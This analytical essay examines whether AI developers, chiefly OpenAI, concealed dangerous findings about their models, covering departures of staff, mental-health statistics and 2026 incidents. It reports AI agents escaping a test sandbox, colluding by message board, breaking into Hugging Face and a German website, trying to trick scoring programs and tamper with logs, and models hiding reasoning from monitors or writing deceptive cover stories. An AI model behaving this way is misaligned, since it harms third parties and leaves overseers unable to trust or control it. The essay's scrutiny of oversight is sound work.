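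Cunningham now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. He can study AI's effects there without OpenAI's approval, but his confidentiality agreement presumably still covers any results he left at OpenAI.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff about the dispute. He said the company should not avoid hard subjects, but argued that it had to build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was not only a research institution but also the one putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research, which covered disruption as well as benefits.

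The spokesperson's reply doesn't settle much, since a team can grow while its employer becomes more selective about what it publishes. Kwon's argument is reasonable in asking a company to help fix the problems it causes. But if OpenAI waits for a solution before publishing research on a problem, the public may wait a long time to hear about job losses. Governments, which would have to retrain workers or pay benefits, can't prepare for losses they haven't heard about.

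### Five projects that OpenAI reportedly dropped

In spring 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that OpenAI did have a rule of roughly this kind. Her anonymous sources said the company would not release something about a problem until it had a solution. They blamed Chris Lehane, who had joined in 2024 and runs its lobbying, for killing or sidelining five research projects. Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on her report by a social scientist unrelated to the William Saunders who testified to the Senate, lists their subjects:

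- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- the divide between urban and rural users
- how ChatGPT steers people's decisions about careers
- long-run economic forecasts.

Lehane, speaking on the record, did not deny that OpenAI had given some research a lower priority. He said the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". "Theoretical" describes the forecasts fairly well, and Kyle Saunders accepts that it may be premature to forecast the long-run effects of such a young technology. But the other four projects would mostly have involved measuring things that were already happening.

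Kyle Saunders calls this "research suppression", but he also writes that OpenAI "chose not to study" some of these questions, and he acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found. If Lehane stopped a project before the economists had analysed any data, there was no result to hide, just as there was none when OpenAI's managers refused the superalignment team the chips for an experiment. The long-run forecasts may be an exception, because Saunders reads Sun's report as suggesting that OpenAI had produced them and decided not to publish them.

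Even finished forecasts would fail the second part of the test for a suppressed finding, because they don't describe dangerous behaviour by a model. The buried forecast about bookkeepers' jobs in the invented case of Tarn failed for the same reason.

The career project comes closer to being research on dangerous model behaviour. If the researchers had found that ChatGPT advised girls to train for worse-paid jobs than boys with the same grades, that would have been an observation of how a model behaves. Such advice could do a lot of damage because so many teenagers ask for it, though some people would hesitate to call it dangerous. Nobody has reported that the project got far enough to find anything like this.

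It is also unclear whom OpenAI owed this research. Its Preparedness Framework promises to publish results only on catastrophic risks, not on jobs. The best argument that OpenAI had a duty to publish it comes from the company's own lobbying. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, a 32-hour working week and extra welfare payments that would start automatically when job losses passed a set level. The paper suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to convince people that AI threatens nobody's job. But a government can't choose a sensible trigger for the payments without good data on who is losing work, and OpenAI had some of the best data on how people use AI.

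Selective publication can mislead people even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose OpenAI's economists finish ten studies, and five find that AI raises wages in an occupation while five find that it lowers them. If the company releases only the first five, a reader who trusts them will conclude that AI generally raises wages. Kyle Saunders compares this with drug companies, which for decades did not publish their failed clinical trials. If Sun's and Wired's sources are right, OpenAI may have downplayed the economic harm from AI without suppressing any finding about a dangerous model.

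Most of these claims come only from anonymous insiders, but the two sets of reports, published months apart, agree with each other and with the principle in Kwon's memo. Miles Brundage had also left in 2024 partly to have more freedom to publish. OpenAI has since started an Economic Research Exchange, in which outside economists study AI's effects on work with help from its own team. The company describes their work as independent. The exchange would address part of Cunningham's complaint if OpenAI can't block papers it dislikes, although it still chooses the researchers.

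### What Adler asked for

Adler spent four years at OpenAI and left in late 2024. In 2021, when he led its product safety team, he discovered that a customer's text-based game was using OpenAI's model to write sexual fantasies, some about children. Players started some of these scenes, and the AI started others. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler doesn't accuse the company of hiding the discovery. He tells the story to explain why OpenAI had been cautious, as it worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots.

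On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the serious mental health problems among ChatGPT's users and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler responded two weeks later in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He thought OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, but he doubted that the danger had passed and said the company should prove that it had. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data.

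Adler's evidence came from outside OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he studied the full chat logs of a man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion while talking to ChatGPT. Brooks escaped it with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Adler found, among other things, that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. This behaviour is alarming, but Adler published it, and a user's chat logs can't show what OpenAI's managers had seen.

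### The October figures

The day before Adler's essay appeared, OpenAI released *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress and described tests of an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The table converts the shares of users into numbers of people by multiplying them by 800 million, the number of weekly users Altman had recently claimed. Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, cites the same figure alongside those shares.

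| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Estimated fall in bad answers in real use since August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable answers on hard tests, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
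| Acceptable answers on hard tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in bad answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first column also covers the hard tests for mental health conversations more broadly, including delusions.

These numbers are easy to misread, partly because the columns overlap. Someone who is suicidal may also be very attached to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions" of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The combined total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the two groups are the same people, to 2.4 million, if nobody is in both.

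The figures also cover only a single week. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If each episode lasted three weeks, as Brooks's did, and nobody had a second one, there would be about 17 groups of that size in a year, or nearly 10 million people. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to tell which estimate is closer.

Errors also matter a great deal when software looks for rare events, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. If 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 other users will report 700 people, or 0.07%. If OpenAI then adjusts the detector, and it still catches 400 but wrongly flags 500, the reported share rises to 0.09%, though nobody's health has changed.

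Finally, the shares count people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Many of them would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. But clinicians told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They were thinking of people prone to delusions, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Most of those people are not in crisis in any given week, so they wouldn't appear in OpenAI's 0.07%, but a flattering chatbot could still make them worse. The newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

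### Why one reading can't show improvement

Adler objected that OpenAI had given no earlier figures for comparison. The October figure of 0.15% for users with signs of suicidal planning would mean the share had halved if it had been 0.30% in April 2025, but risen by half if it had been 0.10%. The October figure alone therefore does not support Altman's claim that the problem had shrunk.

A second measurement wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the share depends on who uses ChatGPT and what they choose to tell it. If the chatbot started brushing off suicidal people, many of them would stop confiding in it, and the share would fall even though the product had become worse for the people who needed help most.

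How often ChatGPT answers distressed people badly is a better measure of its safety, and OpenAI did publish comparisons with earlier models on that measure. Adler was right about the shares of users, but his complaint leaves out these comparisons in the lower half of the table, which support Altman's claim. Some outside support came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who found that the new model did significantly better in conversations simulating mental health crises, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times.

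OpenAI's comparisons also have gaps. It said that bad answers in real use had fallen by 65%, but not how common they had been. The rate could have fallen from 20 to 7 in every 100 sensitive conversations, or from 20 to 7 in every 10,000. The figure also compares the October model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, not with the GPT-4o that people had been using in the spring, when many of the worst cases happened. The clinicians did compare the October model with GPT-4o, and found a smaller improvement. It gave about 39% fewer bad answers in difficult mental health conversations. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

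The most unflattering number in the table is the 27%, which means that the model that had been ChatGPT's default since August fell short in nearly three-quarters of the difficult mental health conversations in OpenAI's own test. The model did much better in ordinary use, because OpenAI had picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong. Still, a company set on hiding its models' faults could have published the 92% without the 27%.

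### Did OpenAI have earlier figures to publish?

OpenAI probably had not measured distress among its users in the spring of 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI may therefore have omitted the comparison because it had nothing to compare with. Adler's complaint would look much more like an allegation of suppression if the company had measured distress and kept the result to itself.

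That was a weak process. OpenAI had good reason to start looking by March 2025, when a study with the MIT researchers produced troubling findings about ChatGPT's heaviest users. It published the findings that month, so it didn't suppress them, but it was slow to act. The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports came in of how badly some users had been affected. OpenAI also did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests for every new model, so it had released the August version of GPT-5 without routinely testing for either.

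Adler's challenge fails the first part of the test for a suppressed finding, because he asked OpenAI to publish data without claiming to know of a hidden result. The updated model dates from early October, and the tests suggest that it was a good deal safer. That weakens any case that Altman misreported OpenAI's progress, even though he announced success 13 days before the company released any evidence. "Mitigated" was a fair word if Altman meant that OpenAI had reduced the problem, though it was misleading if his listeners thought the problem was over.

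OpenAI could still make the missing comparison by running its current detector on a sample of old conversations, if it has kept them. Otherwise, Adler's quarterly reports would help only if the company used the same definitions each time, or published figures under both old and new definitions whenever it changed them. OpenAI has warned that its methods will keep changing and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

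In February 2026, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new figures for the share of users showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. It reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. At October's rates, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. For the number showing signs of suicidal planning to stay at its October level, their share of users would have had to fall from 0.15% to about 0.13%.

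### What the courts may add

Lawsuits are now more likely than voluntary reports to reveal internal data. According to PolitiFact, seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, after the Raines had sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a California court has combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and that there were dozens of private suits by October 2026.

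The eight states that sued that month are relying on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, Xinhua reports, and Iowa's attorney general said the company was "lying to Iowans". That accusation could hold even if OpenAI hid no test results, because a company can mislead customers by calling a product safe when it has barely checked.

Other plaintiffs, victims of the 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning it and decided not to warn the authorities after a "contentious internal debate", according to Mother Jones (2026). If that is true, it is a terrible failure, but the information OpenAI concealed was about a customer's plan. The plaintiffs also say that the attacker used ChatGPT to prepare. If the transcripts show the model helping, and the managers who debated the case read them,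 those managers also knew that their own model had behaved dangerously.

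## What developers disclosed about their own models

OpenAI has not buried every bad test result. It reported that o1 could help experts plan a biological attack and that GPT-4o scored borderline medium for political persuasion. In 2026, several developers published much more alarming results. Outsiders usually can't find out what a company knew beyond what it published. July 2026 was an exception, because the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face left evidence on other people's computers.

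### Results that made the developers look bad

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had spoiled this check in one training run. It had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

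Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought its behaviour had greatly improved. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Penalising a model for admitting to shortcuts may teach it to stop mentioning them while it continues to take them.

Google admitted that it had made a model harder to supervise, and it used the mistake to support its usual policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures are just as useful, but a company will find it easier to publish a mistake that it understands and that supports its existing policy than one it can't explain.

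OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported in the system card that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so these findings give readers a reason to doubt the good results in the same document.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had hacked outside companies in three cases during tests of their hacking ability. Meta reported that one of its models had been told to attack a fictitious company and had broken into a real one whose website used the same name. Both developers blamed a contractor, Irregular, for wrongly giving the models internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Irregular said it had resolved the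 problem.

These admissions show that developers don't hide every bad result, but they are much weaker evidence that developers hide none. If a company finds 20 worrying results and publishes 15, its report will look as frank as one from a company that found 15 and published them all, and franker than one from a company that found only five. Companies also choose what to test for, and they can't report a fault they never looked for, as happened with flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

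### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents, with many copies running at once and using software tools on their own. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product.

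The table combines the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 with the public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | Nothing |
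| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut the system down | Nothing |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the attack and told Hugging Face | Nothing new |
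| 21 July | OpenAI was still investigating | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been colluding since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI finished its report | The full chronology |

OpenAI issued a public disclosure one day after it made the connection, eight days after the break-in ended, and eight weeks after staff saw agents on the internet without permission. It disclosed the May events about ten weeks after they happened.

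OpenAI disclosed this incident in one day, whereas it kept the 2023 break-in from the public for 15 months. But it had little prospect of keeping this one secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence. The speed shows that OpenAI can disclose bad news promptly when someone else already knows part of it, but is weaker evidence of what the company does when nobody else knows.

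OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know in early July that the agents had built themselves a message board, or understand why it mattered. If so, the eight weeks in which the public heard nothing do not meet the third part of the test for a suppressed finding, even though staff had observed dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's process was weak in several places. One team saw the behaviour but the news did not reach the right people, on-call staff let the test continue, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its systems. The company conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

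OpenAI's first account was more flattering. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Two weeks later Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, told the Black Hat audience that staff had not realised the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The two statements are just about compatible, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm on 19 July over activity inside its own network. But most readers of the first statement would have thought that OpenAI had caught the break-in without help, and would not have learned of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary and corrected the picture itself, so this was a mild and short-lived case of a misreported process.

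### What outsiders found

Outsiders pressed OpenAI to disclose more almost immediately. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report a few days later, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI said it needed to finish its review before releasing more, which is a fair reason for a short delay.

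OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written for Redwood, Greenblatt reported that some had spent days trying to trick the test's scoring program and had tried to tamper with logs.

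Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. So OpenAI does not seem to have censored what they found. But it had set the period they mainly studied, 7 to 13 July, so their findings don't establish what happened during the rest of the year.

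Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts from outside that week on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September that these researchers had suggested OpenAI learned of the problem by June and cut off access to the site.

If they are right about June, the German posts are the closest thing to a suppressed finding in the affair. The posts record models taking over someone else's website, and whoever cut off the access must have known something about it. It is unclear whether that person told anyone in authority, or whether OpenAI broke a promise by saying nothing. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face, and hijacking a disused website is less severe than breaking into a working company. But in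 the same update it said that it would keep notifying the owners of services its models had misused. If it knew about the German site and told neither the owner nor the public, its silence would be hard to defend.

### What people blamed

In its August report, OpenAI attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some test tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them further from their assignments. OpenAI added that the safeguards in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

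It is doubtful that these incidents are "rare." OpenAI's own chronology lists agents misbehaving in May, June and July, and Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation.

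Toner blamed haste, saying that the companies work too quickly "to do things well", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She is not a neutral observer, having voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but OpenAI came close to agreeing with her in July, when it announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". William Saunders had blamed OpenAI's security gaps on its pursuit of research speed.

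The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached that level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, admitted that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that these models had.

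OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the threshold applied. It later said that it had stopped all training and use of the research prototype on 25 July, the day her article appeared. The framework would have required roughly the same step for that one model, but OpenAI did not say whether the rule was the reason, so outsiders could not tell from its action how dangerous it had judged the model to be.

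### Senator Blumenthal's questions

Blumenthal asked Altman seven sets of questions and wanted answers by 24 September. Several were about things that OpenAI might have known and not disclosed:

- every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation
- every website that the agents had used to coordinate, when OpenAI had learned of these sites, and why it had not disclosed them
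- whether OpenAI had withheld any information from METR and Redwood, and why it had given them data for only a limited period.

His other questions were mostly about process. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages, when its board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations. He also asked what OpenAI had done to check whether technical changes in its newest model would make oversight harder, and why it had released that model so soon after the incident.

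Blumenthal wrote as a critic, and he was also promoting his own bill to make independent audits mandatory. He took his facts largely from press reports and outside researchers. But he was right to ask about dates, because whether a finding was hidden or missed depends on who knew what in June.

### GPT-6 Astra's two reputations

OpenAI released the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and called it "our most aligned model" in the launch post. It had built a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

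According to Blumenthal, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of a monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) led with the admission that the model was better at hiding. This disclosure is a strong reason to distrust the reassuring result OpenAI also published, because a model that conceals its reasoning from monitors might get a perfect score either by behaving well or by working out what the testers want to see.

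A model that fails none of 100 test runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%. Even at 1%, about 12 in a group of 1,200 agents would go beyond their limits. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had constructed after training and how one of them related to the training and to the incident. This matters because a model may do well in situations like those it trained on and badly in new ones.

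A company can downplay a risk this way without hiding any result. The 0% figure fits in a headline, while the warning about it came a week later in a technical document that few customers will open. But the document is public, and critics based most of their arguments on it. Blumenthal was able to ask why OpenAI had released a model that was harder to monitor only because OpenAI had disclosed that it was.

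### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of these reports, resigned a month later. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, run the safety team's work on transparency and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to a Chinese account of his departure, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Of the critics who have left OpenAI, he was probably the best placed to notice if somebody removed a dangerous result from a report before publication.

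He did not allege that in the passages of his Atlantic essay that the press quoted. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he argued AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He said those failures were growing as the models became more capable, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

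He was therefore alleging weak process. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices", which he probably wouldn't have written if he thought they had hidden evidence.

Robinson had some reason not to accuse the company of concealment. He would have been responsible for any reports that left out dangerous results, and a confidentiality agreement may have limited what he could reveal. But he chose to attack the company in a national magazine when he could have left quietly. If he had thought the reports were incomplete, he would probably have at least hinted at it.

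Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. None of this addresses the staffer's complaint about rushing from one launch to the next. A better answer would have been that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so its testers could stop a release at least once. In April 2025, testers' doubts about GPT-4o's personality had not been enough to stop a release.

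Another dispute from the same week bears more directly on concealment. On 2 October the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and breaking its policies. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had not disclosed enough. He accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought the kind of information involved mattered a great deal. He was right that this matters, because dismissing someone for passing on a dangerous test result could be part of suppressing it, whereas companies ordinarily dismiss people for leaking designs that rivals could copy. Nothing public shows which kind of information the researchers were accused of mishandling, and TechCrunch reported no link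 to Robinson's departure.

### What employees told Axios

More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios in November 2026 for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or had written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

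Unlike Robinson, these sources described dangerous model behaviour that their employers had seen. That meets the first two parts of the test for a suppressed finding, and probably the third, since the companies were debating whether to release the models. The fourth part is harder to meet, because the sources did not accuse either company of hiding a particular result from its board, a regulator or anyone else with a right to it. They said that nobody had found a technical solution. Some thought the problem fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Those with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which is a prediction about a future decision. Several employees also felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

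The general danger was also public knowledge. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and OpenAI had already reported milder versions of the same behaviour in Astra. The public did not know the details about the unreleased models, such as how often they deceived their monitors and in which tests.

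OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in training a recent model. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the internal models had behaved as the employees described.

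Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect customers from a model that nobody can control, but companies usually tell the public about a model when they launch it. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, and Robinson's 12 reports all accompanied launches. If a model behaved badly in testing and never launched, OpenAI might not publish a system card for it, and could withhold the results without breaking that promise.

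## What the missing disclosures prove, and whether developers downplay their own risks

Former insiders have described many failures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none has publicly identified a dangerous test result that either company hid. The table lists the main allegations about the two companies' conduct up to 2025, including a few from journalists, lawmakers or lawyers.

| Claim | Kind | Best evidence | Company's reply | Present status |
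|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Weak process | Microsoft's own admission | Denied it, then conceded | Largely settled |
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Misreported process | Insiders' accounts in Hagey's book | Cites a law firm's review that let Altman stay | Unresolved |
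| Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Misreported process | Murati's sworn testimony | Cites the same review | The jury did not rule on it |
| OpenAI denied the superalignment team the chips it had promised | Weak process, possibly misreported | Several anonymous accounts, plus Leike and Saunders by name | Says the promise covered the whole company | OpenAI has published no budgets |
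| Exit agreements threatened the equity of staff who criticised OpenAI | A ban on criticism | Company documents | Apologised and lifted the ban | Confidentiality agreements remain |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week | Weak process | Confirmation from a member of the testing team | "Didn't cut corners" | Both sides accept the week and dispute whether it was enough |
| OpenAI released a flattering update despite testers' doubts | Weak process | OpenAI's post-mortem | Admitted the mistake | OpenAI withdrew the update |
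| OpenAI hid that GPT-4o's self-harm safeguards weakened in long chats | Possible suppressed finding | OpenAI's later test scores | Says it learned this over time | In court; the date of discovery is unknown |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models | Weak process | Saunders's sworn testimony | No specific answer | OpenAI has since tightened its controls |
| OpenAI kept a 2023 break-in from the public | Concealed security incident | Anonymous sources, largely confirmed by a spokesperson | No customer data lost | Settled in substance |
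| OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a security memo | Weak process | His own account | Denies it | Unresolved |
| Google DeepMind blocked unflattering research papers | Possible suppressed finding | Anonymous scientists, and Carlini in part | Says it balances research with competition | Nobody has identified a dangerous result |
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report | Weak process | Public dates | Called the release experimental | Google published the report late |
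| OpenAI held back research on AI's economic harm | Withheld research, not about dangerous models | Anonymous staff | Says it has expanded the research | Nobody has identified a finished study |
| OpenAI had not proved that ChatGPT was safer for people in distress | Weak process | OpenAI's own figures | Published test results | No newer figures for most of the same signs |

Eight of the 15 cases are mainly about weak process, and two are about misreported process. Only two might involve suppressed findings, and the evidence for those is thin. The Raines' lawyers inferred one from scores that OpenAI published in 2025, and the other depends on the contents of papers that nobody outside Google has read.

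The evidence about India is stronger than it looked when Microsoft first denied the allegation. In a letter to Altman dated 8 August 2024, Senator Warren's office (2024) wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial after Kokotajlo's disclosure and press scrutiny, and had admitted that people in India used an early GPT-4 before the safety board approved it. Microsoft thus apparently conceded both parts of Kokotajlo's account within about two months, well before The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026.

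According to Tech Brew, that investigation also reported that the superalignment team received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, after the company had pledged 20%. Even if OpenAI's total had doubled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, still less than the 5% a year needed to deliver 20% evenly over four years.

### Four explanations for the silence

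Perhaps insiders haven't named a hidden result because there wasn't one. If so, a search of OpenAI's records should not find one. The best test so far is Musk's lawsuit, because his lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and he owned a competitor. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), they attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. A buried test result would have helped their case, but the best they produced on safety was evidence of a false account of a review. However, the suit was about a charity's purpose, so they had little reason to demand every test log.

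Contracts may also have kept people quiet, but not very effectively, because many kinds of confidential facts got out. Anonymous insiders told reporters about the 2023 break-in, the week of tests on GPT-4o and DeepMind's blocked papers. In September 2026, the New York Times obtained internal emails about safety, in a story Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Someone willing to leak those emails could presumably leak a test result too, though that may be riskier, because if only six people have seen the result, the company could quickly find the leaker.

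Leaking can cost people their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involved their work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. If they shared an alarming test result, they may be the insiders whose absence has been puzzling, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said what information was involved. The dismissals came too late to explain why people were silent in 2024 and 2025, though Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 could have deterred them from speaking.

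A third possibility is that the people who left were never in a position to see such a result. If so, their complaints should match their jobs, and most do. Former directors complained about what Altman had told them, superalignment researchers about chips, and an economist about economic research. But Murati ran OpenAI's technology, the Washington Post's sources knew its safety testing, and David Robinson oversaw 12 safety reports. They were much better placed to see such a result, and they too described failures of process.

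Finally, the tests may have been too weak to reveal dangerous behaviour. If so, users or outsiders should often discover it before the developer understands it. This has happened repeatedly. Users in India got hostile replies from Bing's chatbot before its launch, customers noticed GPT-4o's flattery immediately, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

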